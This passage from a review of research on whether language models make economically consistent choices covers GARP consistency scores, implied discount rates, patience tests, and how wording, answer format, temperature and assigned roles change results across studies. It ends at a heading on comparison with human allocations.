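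Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2023 study. They gave its risk and social tasks, again with 25 rounds and 100 runs per domain, to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two small models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows their mean CCEIs below those of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the original study.

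| Model | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | not run | 0.994 | not run |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | not run | 0.999 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | not run | 0.968 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | not run | 0.994 | not run |

All four newer models scored significantly higher than random choosers. Three of them always gave a usable answer, and Llama failed to do so in only one run of the risk task.

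These averages are a poor measure of progress since 2023, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored within 0.003 of the maximum in every domain. GPT-4o's social score is slightly lower than its predecessor's, but the procedures were different. Wang and colleagues asked each question in a separate message, with the earlier dialogue attached. They gave the models no role and used each provider's default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o. Such details can greatly affect the scores of small models. Llama and Qwen scored much lower when a single prompt contained all 25 rounds.

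The order of the domains by score also varied between models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on risk than on social, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had, but Llama and Qwen scored higher on social. A model's score in one domain is therefore a poor predictor of its score in another, including time.

### The PyGAAMAS comparison

Morge also scores models in *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing how language-model agents behave in economic games. In one game, an investor divides 100 points between two assets with changing returns. Each model plays 25 rounds, and Morge repeats this 30 times at temperature 0.

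GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0. Mistral-Small and Mixtral 8x7B came next. According to an earlier version of the project's description, Mistral-Small consistently scored above 0.75. Llama 3 ranged from 0.2 to 0.74, and another version of DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 0.15 to 0.83.

The low scores are surprising because random choosers averaged about 0.72 on the 2023 budgets, which is above most of Llama 3's range. To score 0.2 on the usual calculation, a model would have to put nearly all its points on an asset that paid far less than the other in one round, then put nearly all of them on the other asset in a round where the returns were reversed.

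The formula may be the reason. A standard CCEI for this task compares amounts of money, using the number of points needed to buy a dollar as the price. Morge instead describes calculating the budget by multiplying the points on each asset by its return per point. This treats the points as the goods and the returns as their prices, so an asset with a higher return counts as more expensive.

The table below shows both calculations for two investors. In round 1, a point returns 0.80 dollars on asset A or 0.40 dollars on asset B, and in round 2 the returns swap.

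| | Always chooses the better asset | Always splits evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: points on A / B | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Round 2: points on A / B | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| CCEI from dollars and their prices | 1 | 1 |
| CCEI from points and returns | 0.5 | 1 |

The first investor earns 80 dollars each time and is perfectly consistent. In the calculation from points and returns, however, this investor appears in both rounds to pay 80 for a bundle when the other round's bundle cost only 40. If the returns were 1 dollar and 0.20 dollars, reversed in the second round, the same sensible behavior would score 0.2. An investor who never reacts to the returns scores 1.

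If the program works as described, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 could therefore have scored low because they put points where those points earned the most, and a model could have scored perfectly by giving the same answer 25 times. The code may handle prices differently from the description, however. Until someone checks it, these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models or comparing them with the 2023 results.

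It is also unclear whether the game belongs with the risk tasks. Chen and colleagues told their model that it had a 50 percent chance of being paid from each asset, which gives a cautious chooser a reason to spread the points. Morge describes no such lottery. If both assets are certain to pay, an investor who wants money should always choose the one with the better return.

### No rerun of the time budgets

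*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies GARP to a moral survey instead of budgets. Models answer the survey several times, with different but overlapping sets of possible answers. The paper defines its index as one minus the usual CCEI, so 0 is the best score. Its results have no direct bearing on how a model divides money between dates.

No study appears to have repeated the time or food budgets with a newer model. The reruns covered risk and social preferences. Andrews's August 2026 survey of the evidence cites only the 2023 study for time budgets. The time score of 0.997 therefore comes from a single model from 2023.

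Researchers have tested the patience of later models in other formats. *EconEvals* uses either/or choices. In one of the 12 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, Goli and Singh gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a choice between payments at different times. The models had to pick from fixed options, so the answers don't show how they would divide a budget as the rates change.

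## The discounting that a model's allocations imply

GPT-3.5 Turbo's time allocations were consistent enough for Chen and colleagues to fit a utility function to them. The fit implies a discount rate of about 21 percent a year, but the margin of error is so wide that the model may not have discounted at all.

### From points to an interest rate

The function they fitted is

$$U = \alpha\,u(x_{\text{today}}) + (1-\alpha)\,u(x_{\text{later}}), \qquad u(x) = \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

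where α is the weight on today and ρ is curvature, as before. When α is 0.5, the two dates count equally. Dividing the whole expression by α gives the earlier formula for present bias and discounting, with (1 − α)/α in the place of βδ.

Suppose a point returns M dollars today or N dollars in a month, and the chooser puts a share s of the points on today. At the best split, moving a little more of the budget from one date to the other gains exactly as much utility as it loses. Solving for that split gives

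$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}} \left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The first factor reflects impatience. The second reflects the response to the returns, which ranges from none at ρ = 0 to corner allocations as ρ approaches 1.

Chen and colleagues pooled the answers from all the time runs, leaving out any run with a CCEI below 0.95. They estimated α at 0.504 and ρ at 0.466, each with a standard error of 0.003. They don't turn the weight into an interest rate, but the arithmetic on their published figures is short:

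1. The monthly discount factor is (1 − α)/α = 0.496/0.504, or about 0.984.
2. The monthly interest rate is 1/0.984 − 1, or about 1.6 percent.
3. Compounded over twelve months, this is 1.016¹² − 1, or about 21 percent a year.

### How firm is the 21 percent?

The 95 percent confidence interval for α runs from about 0.498 to 0.510. At the lower end, money in a month is worth slightly more than money today, and the annual rate is about minus 9 percent. At the upper end, the annual rate is about 60 percent. The range is this wide because the monthly rate compounds over the year, so an error of one percentage point in it becomes an error of a dozen or more in the annual rate. Rounding α to three decimals is enough to leave the annual rate anywhere from 18 to 24 percent.

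Estimates from single runs are far less precise. When Chen and colleagues fitted the function to each run separately, the average α was again 0.504, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.020. A run one standard deviation above the average implies a discount rate of more than 200 percent a year, while a run one standard deviation below it implies that the model would pay heavily to receive its money later. The 25 answers in a run are therefore too few to measure a model's patience with this task.

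Still, there is some reason to think the tilt toward today is real. The researchers also estimated α for ten other versions of the time task, which used higher temperatures or told the model to play a particular kind of person. All eleven estimates fell between 0.503 and 0.505. If the true value were exactly 0.5, it would be very unlikely for all eleven to land above it, provided that each version used its own random rates.

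A tilt toward today could reflect either impatience or a slight preference for the first option, because the prompts always named today first and asked for today's points first. Swapping the order in half of the runs would have helped distinguish impatience from an order effect.

The tilt toward today is also tiny. When both dates pay the same return, the fitted function predicts 50.7 points for today instead of 50. The estimate of discounting therefore depends entirely on an average shift of 0.7 points, although the model seems to have answered in steps of 5.

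### The proportional rule

Both estimates are close to one half, and if they were exactly one half, the formula for the split would become very simple. With α = 0.5 the first factor is 1, and with ρ = 0.5 the exponent on M/N is 1, so

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{points on today} = 100 \cdot \frac{M}{M+N}$$

A chooser following the proportional rule divides the points between the two dates in proportion to what a point pays on each. If a point pays 0.80 dollars today and 0.20 dollars in a month, the chooser puts 80 points on today and 20 on the later date. The payments are more unequal than the points, at 64 dollars today and 4 dollars in a month.

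The table compares the rule with the fitted function. The last column shows a truly impatient chooser with the same curvature, for whom a dollar in a month counts 0.80 as much as a dollar today. Each entry is the number of points allocated to today, calculated from the published estimates rather than taken from the model's answers.

| Return per point today / later | Proportional rule | Fitted function | Discount factor of 0.80 |
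|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 80 | 77.6 | 83.6 |
| 0.80 / 0.40 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 73.6 |
| 0.60 / 0.60 | 50 | 50.7 | 60.3 |
| 0.40 / 0.80 | 33.3 | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| 0.20 / 0.80 | 20 | 23.5 | 31.2 |

Over the range of returns in the experiment, the rule and the fitted function differ by at most about 3.5 points. But when the returns are equal, the impatient chooser puts about 10 more points on today than the rule implies.

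The estimate of 0.466 (standard error 0.003) is clearly below 0.5, so the model's splits were on average slightly more even than the proportional rule requires. This difference could come from the rule the model followed or from rounding. A model could also apply the proportional rule without taking the month's delay into account, in which case an α near 0.5 would be little evidence of how it values time.

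In its sample answer at 0.80 and 0.20, the model put 75 points on today, fewer than either the rule or the fitted function predicts. A single answer is also weak evidence of how the model discounts, because a change of 5 points can turn an implied preference for waiting into extreme impatience. At the fitted curvature, 75 points imply a monthly discount factor of 1.06, which means money in a month is worth more than money now. An answer of 80 would have implied a factor of 0.91, or a discount rate of about 210 percent a year.

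### One pair of dates

Compounding the monthly figure twelve times to get 21 percent also assumes that each month of waiting reduces the value of money by the same percentage. The experiment could not test this assumption because the model only chose between today and one month later, and very different kinds of discounting can produce the same discount over a single month.

The next table shows what 100 dollars received at various dates would be worth today under three discount functions, ignoring curvature. Each function matches the estimated discount factor of 0.984 for the first month.

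| Kind of discounting | Due in 1 month | Due in 1 year | Due in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (δ = 0.984) | $98.4 | $82.5 | $14.7 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.016 per month) | $98.4 | $83.8 | $34.1 |
| Present bias only (β = 0.984, δ = 1) | $98.4 | $98.4 | $98.4 |

In the last row, the chooser discounts any delayed amount by 1.6 percent, however long the delay, so the annual rate is 1.6 percent instead of 21 percent.

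Two further pairs of dates would be enough to tell these patterns apart in principle. An experimenter could keep the wait at one month and make both payments later, first at one and two months from now, then at two and three. A constant rate gives the same discount factor in all three pairs. Present bias lowers the factor only in the first pair, the only one that includes today. Hyperbolic discounting makes the factor rise gradually from pair to pair. Lengthening the wait while keeping today as the sooner date is less useful, because both present bias and hyperbolic discounting can make the rate fall as the wait grows.

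If such an experiment estimated α as precisely as the 2023 study did, its estimate of β would be accurate to within about 0.03. That would easily be enough to detect the β of 0.7 suggested for people, but not a β of 0.99. Hyperbolic discounting as weak as the 2023 estimates suggest would also be almost impossible to distinguish from discounting at a constant rate, because the discount factor would rise only from 0.9841 to 0.9846 over the three pairs.

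### Either/or choices over longer waits

Most studies of discounting in language models have used choices between two dated payments, which make it easy to vary the delay. *LLM economicus?*, by Ross, Kim and Lo, covers the widest range of delays. The researchers asked nine models to choose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a sum between $0 and $1,000 now. They asked about 217 combinations of amount and delay, 100 times each, at temperature 1. For each delay, they found the immediate sum that a model chose half the time, then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these points.

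Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed two basic checks before a discounting curve was fitted to their answers. The value a model placed on $1,000 had to fall as the delay grew, and the model had to prefer some money to none. All three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with a similar design. The curve fitted the two OpenAI models almost perfectly, but it explained only 57 percent of the variation in Gemini's switching points, so a single discounting parameter describes Gemini poorly.

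GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the six that failed. In some questions it chose $0 now over a positive sum later, as did Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models. No discount rate can justify that choice. The result is strange because GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed GARP in 89 of 100 time runs. Its high consistency in the allocation task did not carry over to a simpler-looking question about the same subject, though Chen and colleagues may not have used the June 2023 release that Ross, Kim and Lo tested.

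The patience test in *EconEvals*, which offers $100 now or a larger amount later, covers shorter waits and smaller sums. Fish and colleagues gave it to three models. For a one-month wait, the later amount rose from $100.10 to $105 in steps of 10 cents. For five years, it rose from $111 to $250 in steps of a dollar. They asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repeats. The table shows the annual interest rate, between 0 and 20 percent with continuous compounding, that best fitted each model's choices.

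| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All four waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.35% | 11.85% | 10.45% | 13.40% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.35% | 4.55% | 8.00% | 5.80% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.35% | 6.60% | 6.00% | 6.25% | 7.0% |

These rates look like ordinary borrowing and investment returns, and GPT-4o's hardly changes between six months and five years. The one-month column is an exception, with exactly the same rate for three models from three companies. That rate corresponds to switching to the later payment at about $101.10, which suggests that the models were waiting for an offer above $101 rather than applying an interest rate. At 6 percent a year, GPT-4o should have accepted about $100.50. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may have allowed for the inconvenience of waiting, and note that another group attributed a similar result to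 hyperbolic discounting. Because the sooner payment was always immediate, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also report how well the best rate fits each model, on a scale where 1 means the model's choices switch cleanly at a single amount. GPT-4o scored 0.88, Claude 0.80 and Gemini 0.76. They say random answers score 0, but their published formula gives coin flips a score of 0.5. Gemini's choices were therefore only about halfway between random and perfectly orderly, so small differences between its rates at different waits shouldn't be given too much weight.

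### Reasoning models and instructions about time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help with interest calculations. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models, some of them reasoning models, on a list of eight questions. Each question offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to name the first question in which it would choose to wait.

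The study mainly examined whether an instruction could change a model's answer. It compared each model's average discount factor when told to be future-oriented with its average when told to be present-oriented. The largest possible change was 0.33, from 0.95 to 0.62. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and xAI's Grok-3-mini, came close to it. The other ten did not, and some, including GPT-4o, tended to discount more when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied widely.

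For the two models that responded, a discount factor reflects both the model and its instructions. Without an instruction to be present- or future-oriented, both leaned toward the future when they were told to act as an AI, and toward immediate money when they were told to imagine themselves as humans living through a disaster. GPT-3.5 Turbo was likewise told to act as a human decision maker in the task that produced its estimate of 0.984.

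The list is too coarse to measure ordinary discounting. Its smallest useful step is between 19 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. That is a 5 percent gain for waiting three weeks, or about 140 percent a year when compounded, so a model that discounts at 7 percent a year and one that discounts at 100 percent would both switch at the second question. The sums are also so small that a chooser may ignore them.

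The models' explanations suggest that few of them factored in interest. Only Grok's mentioned a discount-rate calculation. A DeepSeek model switched to the later payment at the seventh question, so it had chosen 15 cents over waiting three more weeks for 20 cents, giving up a gain of a third. Its explanation was that 6 cents was a large enough difference to justify waiting and that 1 or 2 cents was not. When the researchers asked how it knew, its answer was that it had no preferences of its own and had modeled how people commonly decide.

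Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a more basic problem in a small reasoning model. They offered it a smaller payment sooner or a larger one later, varying both the delay d and the premium r, which is the percentage by which the later payment was larger. They then fitted

$$P(\text{later}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\,d + b_r\,r)$$

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A chooser who discounts should wait more often when the premium is higher (b_r above 0) and less often when the delay is longer (b_d below 0). The premium needed to keep the choice at fifty-fifty then rises with the delay.

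Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters, required less compensation for a longer wait, as if someone wanted 10 percent extra to wait a month but only 5 percent to wait a year. A discount factor that falls with time can't produce this pattern. Qwen3-8B, which is about twice as large, required more compensation for longer delays, although it discounted only weakly over short ones.

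Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly according to expected value in gambles with stated probabilities, so it was not generally erratic. They also found that reasoning made the models they tested more consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice. Neither those axioms nor GARP require later money to be worth less, so a model can satisfy them and still value later money more than sooner money.

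### Why the two kinds of task can disagree

One reason is curvature, which the allocation task estimates separately and which Fish and colleagues left out when they calculated interest rates. With the function fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chooser who gives up $100 today needs a later payment X for which

$$0.504 \times 100^{0.466} = 0.496 \times X^{0.466}$$

The solution is X = $103.49, a return of 3.5 percent a month or 51 percent a year, although the same function has a discount rate of 21 percent. The best-fitting rate in *EconEvals* could not have reached 51 percent because the search stopped at 20 percent.

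Curvature may therefore explain part of the steep discounting in *LLM economicus?*, which also treated the value of money as proportional to its amount. It can't explain all the differences between the studies, because they also used different models, sums ranging from 13 cents to $1,000, and waits ranging from three weeks to half a century. In experiments, people have discounted small sums more steeply than large ones, whereas the power function fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts the same rate for any amount.

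The format may also change how a model arrives at its answer. When dividing points, a model can compromise by following the proportional rule, which requires no judgment about how much a month's wait is worth. It can't use that rule to choose between $100 now and $104 later, so it needs some other basis, which might be an interest rate, a round number or a common remark about the value of patience.

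Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose between $40 today with $10 in a month and $72 today with $2 in a month. The payments come from 50-and-50 and 90-and-10 splits at returns of 0.80 today and 0.20 in a month. The model chose the first option and explained that the extra money later made the total more attractive, although that option totaled $50 and the other $74. The function fitted to the model's allocations ranks the second option higher. With that function's curvature, the choice makes sense only if money in a month is worth at least 14 percent more than money today.

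That is a single reply, but a larger test would be easy to run on a current model. Researchers could estimate the model's utility function from its allocations over several pairs of dates, calculate where it should switch options in a list of either/or questions, and then ask those questions in new conversations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and a one-month wait, the predicted switch was at $103.49.

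## How wording, answer format and assigned role change the scores

GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency scores were near-perfect when the questions stated what one point would pay. Chen and colleagues also gave it the same budgets with the exchange rate inverted and, separately, with a list of ready-made options. Consistency fell sharply in both cases. Changing the temperature, or telling the model to act as a child or a college graduate, made almost no difference.

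### The same budgets in points per dollar

In the usual wording, each point put on today returns 0.80 dollars and each point put on the later date returns 0.20 dollars. With price framing, every 1.25 points put on today return 1 dollar, as do every 5 points put on the later date. The payments are the same in both wordings. The researchers rounded the price-framing numbers to two decimals, which changes a rate by at most half a percent.

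| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Mean price response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.901 | 34% | −0.053 |
| Time | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 |
| Social | 0.698 | 88% | 0.267 |
| Food | 0.894 | 49% | −0.499 |

The model's social score, which measures how consistently it divided money with another person, is slightly lower than the average of about 0.72 for choosers who pick splits at random.

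Even a fixed split of the points gives a price response of −1, so values near zero in the risk and time tasks suggest that the model tended to put more points where they earned less. In the social task, this tendency was strong enough to make the average price response positive.

The model could convert points to dollars when asked. Chen and colleagues repeated their comprehension questions with the new wording, 25 times each, and again found no misunderstanding. In one reply, the model correctly calculated that a point allocated to today was worth 1/1.25 dollars, or $0.80.

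The model's sample allocations at these rates were less reliable. In the time task, it put 40 points on today and 60 on the later date, which gave 32 dollars now and 12 in a month. With the usual wording, it had put 75 points on today. It described the 60 points as a bet on higher future returns, although each earned a quarter as much as a point on today. In the food task, it correctly identified meat as having the better rate and gave it 80 points. In the social task, it allocated all 100 points to itself.

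Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences from these runs because the choices were too inconsistent for them to assume a stable goal. The estimated discount rate of 21 percent a year therefore applies to only one of the two wordings.

### Can an even split explain the drop?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have drifted toward the midpoint on an unfamiliar question because texts about dividing things often mention a "50-50 split". They present this as a conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because a chooser who puts 50 points on each date in every round has a CCEI of 1 and a price response of −1.

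An even split of the dollars would be just as consistent. Someone who always wants equal payments is maximizing the smaller of the two, which is a stable goal. The ratio of dollars today to dollars later would then stay the same at every price. This fits the near-zero values in the risk and time tasks, but it does not explain why so many runs scored below 0.9.

Misreading the numbers could explain it. A larger number means a better rate with the usual wording but a worse one with price framing. The table, which is an invented example rather than a published finding, shows the arithmetic for a chooser who overlooks this change and puts every point on the date with the larger displayed number.

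| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return per point, today / later | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.90 |
| Displayed points per dollar, today / later | 1.11 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 1.11 |
| Points on today / later | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Dollars today / later | 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 |
| Cost of the other round's bundle | 55.6 points | 55.6 points |

In each round the chooser could have bought the other round's bundle for 55.6 points, so the CCEI is about 0.56. With returns of 0.90 and 0.20, reversed in the second round, the CCEI would be 0.22. A model that made this mistake in all 25 rounds would usually score far below even 0.698, so if GPT-3.5 Turbo made it, it must have done so only some of the time or in a milder form.

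One milder form follows from the proportional rule, which closely described the model's answers in the usual wording. Suppose the model applied that rule directly to the displayed numbers. At 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, it would put 20 points on today and 80 on the later date, and receive 16 dollars on each. The payments come out equal at any rates. If a point returns M dollars today or N dollars in a month, then

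$$\text{dollars today} = 100 \cdot \frac{1/M}{1/M + 1/N} \cdot M = \frac{100}{1/M + 1/N} = \text{dollars later}$$

A model that uses this mistaken rule in every round is following the equal-dollar rule and scores 1. Its score can fall if it converts the rates in some rounds but not others. For example, if a point returns 1.00 dollar today or 0.10 in a month and the model doesn't convert, it gets 9.09 dollars at each date. In another round the returns are 0.50 and 0.15, and the model converts them correctly, getting 38.46 dollars today and 3.46 in a month. The first bundle would take 79 of the 100 points in the second round, and the second bundle would take 73 in the first, so the CCEI is 0.79.

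Occasional conversion would also produce a price response between 0 and −1, as in the risk, time and food tasks. Only a cruder error, such as putting most of the points on the larger number, would explain the positive price response in the social task. A researcher with the individual answers could check which rule each answer fits best.

### Eleven ready-made options

In the list format, the model saw 11 pairs of payments and had to name the best. At returns of 0.80 and 0.20, the list should run from nothing today and 20 dollars later to 80 dollars today and nothing later. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the two payments in option *i*:

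$$M_i = (i-1) \times 10 \times M, \qquad N_i = 100 - (i-1) \times 10 \times N$$

The second half can't be right as printed. For the tenth option it gives 72 dollars today and 82 later, while the study's own comprehension question uses 72 and 2. Adding a pair of brackets fixes it:

$$N_i = \bigl(100 - (i-1) \times 10\bigr) \times N$$

Adding the missing brackets gives 2 dollars for the tenth option and 10 for the sixth, which matches the pair of 40 and 10 in another question. The omission is probably a typing error. If the program had used the printed version, every option in this list would have included an extra 80 dollars in a month, and scores based on a 100-point budget would be wrong.

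| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with a CCEI below 0.9 | Mean price response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.843 | 51% | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.871 | 33% | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.780 | 55% | −0.533 |

With this format, scores fell least on the time task and most on the food task, whereas price framing lowered scores most on the social task.

A third of the time runs and more than half of the food runs scored below 0.90. The 10-point steps can't explain this, because the steps alone never lower a consistent chooser's score that far.

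The model also chose the ends of the list much more often than it had chosen corner allocations when dividing points freely. Chen and colleagues also conjecture that the model may associate lists of options with the common phrase "all or nothing", which leads it to pick the first or last item. Always picking the last item would be consistent, since someone who cared only about today's money would do the same. Switching between the ends is riskier, because one mistaken choice can greatly lower the consistency score of an otherwise sensible run.

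Suppose the model normally takes the end with the larger payment. In the first round, the ends are 40 dollars today and 80 dollars later, and it picks the 40 by mistake. In the second, the ends are 50 dollars today and 60 dollars later, and it correctly picks the 60. The 40 dollars today would have taken 80 points in the second round, and the 60 dollars later would have taken 75 points in the first. The CCEI for the whole run can therefore be no higher than 0.80.

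The list of options always began with allocating the whole budget to the later date and ended with allocating it all to today, so a model that tended to choose the last item would look impatient.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the effect of position in a different task. They asked twelve models to pick one asset from a short menu that gave each asset's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models ranked the assets consistently and rejected assets that were plainly worse. But moving an asset within the menu could change how strongly a model favored it, and so could adding a third asset that no sensible investor would choose.

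Their method shows when such shifts matter. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the probability of choosing option A over option B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/\tau}}$$

Here *u* is the score and τ is the temperature. Take τ = 1 and suppose that moving option A down the menu lowers its score by 1. If A originally scored 3 higher than B, the probability of choosing A falls from 95 to 88 percent, so the model still usually picks A. If A scored only 0.5 higher, the probability falls from 62 to 38 percent, and the model now usually picks B. Consistent with this, Buchanan and Foster found that these effects changed choices only when a model was close to indifferent. A list of 11 payment pairs that change in small steps is likely to include several in which the two options score almost equally.

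### How much the changes affected people

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each human subject to one of the three versions, with more than 110 people in each. They then pooled the four domains and estimated how much each format changed people's scores and the model's scores.

| Change from the usual version | People | Additional change for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Total for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
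| CCEI, price framing | −0.027 | −0.127 | −0.154 |
| CCEI, list of 11 options | −0.009 | −0.138 | −0.147 |
| Price response, price framing | +0.045 | +0.828 | +0.873 |
| Price response, list of 11 options | +0.079 | +0.360 | +0.439 |

Price framing lowered people's consistency too, but the model's drop was more than five times as large. With the tasks pooled, the list lowered people's consistency by only 0.009, which could be due to chance, although Chen and colleagues found significant drops in the risk and time tasks taken separately.

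GPT-3.5 Turbo's average CCEI was an estimated 0.024 higher than people's with the usual wording, but 0.103 lower with price framing and 0.114 lower with the list. A researcher who had used only price framing or only the list would have concluded that the model was less consistent than people.

### Newer models and other formats

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the risk and social budget tasks. The standard version had one question per message, the second put all 25 rounds in a single prompt, and the third used a list of 21 options in steps of 5 points. The table gives the mean CCEI.

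| Model and domain | Standard version | All rounds in one prompt | List of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
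| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Scores for the two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, hardly changed, while those for the small models dropped in every case. Putting all the questions in one prompt lowered the small models' scores the most and brought Qwen's risk score close to the random average on the 2023 budgets. Wang and colleagues suspect that a single prompt gives a model less opportunity to work through the rounds in sequence. This can't be a general weakness of language models, because the two large models did about equally well in both formats.

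Wang and colleagues also conclude that the progress from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o has removed the harm done by lists. But the two studies used different lists, which weakens the evidence for this. In the 2023 study, each option was a pair of dollar amounts, such as 72 and 2, and the question did not mention the rates. Wang and colleagues listed splits of the points, such as 90 and 10, and stated the return on each point. With these options, a model could apply its usual rule for dividing points and pick the nearest split. GPT-4o may handle dollar pairs equally well, but this experiment did not test that.

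Wang and colleagues also did not include a points-per-dollar version, so the newer models have no comparable result for GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest drop in either study, from 0.997 to 0.698 on the social task.

One model's scores also changed with the size of the returns. Wang and colleagues multiplied all the returns by 10, 100 or 1,000, so that a point might pay 830 dollars instead of 0.83. This leaves relative prices unchanged, so a chooser following the proportional rule would give the same answers. But Qwen's risk score fell from 0.980 to 0.932 when returns were multiplied by 10, 0.899 by 100 and 0.802 by 1,000. Its social score fell to 0.935 at the largest stakes. The other three models showed no such pattern.

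Smaller changes to the instructions had smaller effects. Removing the statement that one round would determine the payoff lowered GPT-4o's risk score by 0.004. In the risk task, this version also omitted an instruction to maximize the payoff, so either omission could have caused the decrease. Removing the worked example did not significantly change the risk scores, but in the social task it slightly raised GPT-4o's score and lowered those of DeepSeek and Qwen.

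These results agree with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers ask one question per message and let the model divide the points freely. This makes studies easier to compare, but these are also the conditions in which the small models did best. A user who pastes 25 budget questions into one message might get much less consistent answers from the same model.

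### Temperature

Like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the four newer models were about equally consistent at every temperature. Wang and colleagues tested each one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant differences.

A likely reason temperature has little effect on the CCEI is that raising it mainly affects close decisions, and contradictions between two nearly equal bundles barely lower the score. A model with a clear favorite gives much the same answer at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1. If one of two options has a logit 3 higher than the other, the model has a 99.8 percent chance of choosing it at 0.5 and a 95 percent chance at 1.

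The scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo leave out its invalid replies, which reached nearly 10 percent at a temperature of 1. If the model was more likely to give an invalid reply on rounds where it would also have chosen badly, the scores overstate its consistency at high temperatures.

### Assigned identities and occupations

Chen and colleagues replaced "human decision maker" in the instructions with eight other descriptions. The model had to act as a woman or a man, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or African American person. None of these descriptions significantly changed its consistency, price response or estimated preferences.

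The researchers take this as some reassurance that the model treats demographic groups alike, but the test changed only who the model was supposed to be, not whom it was advising. A model could give the same answers as a woman and as a man and still advise female and male users differently. The tested model may also have ignored the descriptions altogether. The proportional rule uses only the two returns, so a model following it would give the same answers even when told to be a child.

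Wang and colleagues used the same eight identities and added six occupations, including economist, mathematician and journalist, each with a description of the job's tasks. They compared each of the 14 roles with the standard version across four models and two domains, making 112 comparisons, and found no significant change in the CCEI.

The same roles did significantly change the same models' decisions in games about sharing money, cooperating and taking risks, in 36 percent of comparisons. Occupations had an effect in 48 percent of comparisons, against 26 percent for demographic descriptions. A role could therefore make a model more generous without changing how consistent it is. The CCEI, the only result that Wang and colleagues report for roles in the budget tasks, would not show that change.

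Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite result for expert roles. The average CCEI was 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an agent acting as an economist and 0.127 for one acting as a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialization makes models less rational.

These figures are doubtful. Wen gives GPT's score in the 2023 study as 0.873, but it was at least 0.997 in every domain with the usual wording. Wen also describes the agents inconsistently. In one place they are all OpenAI's o1-mini with different instructions, and in another the basic agent follows simple decision rules and the experts have had special training.

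The score of 0.127 is more likely to come from a calculation error than from an effect of expertise. It is far below the average for random choices, and it is hard to reconcile with the 88 GARP violations that Wen reports for this agent in 100 runs. If 88 is the total, at least 12 runs had no violations and scored 1, which adds 0.12 to the average. The other 88 runs would then have to average less than 0.01, but no run can score below 0.10 when returns are between 0.10 and 1 dollar per point. The economist role also made no significant difference to any of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested.

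## Comparison with human allocations

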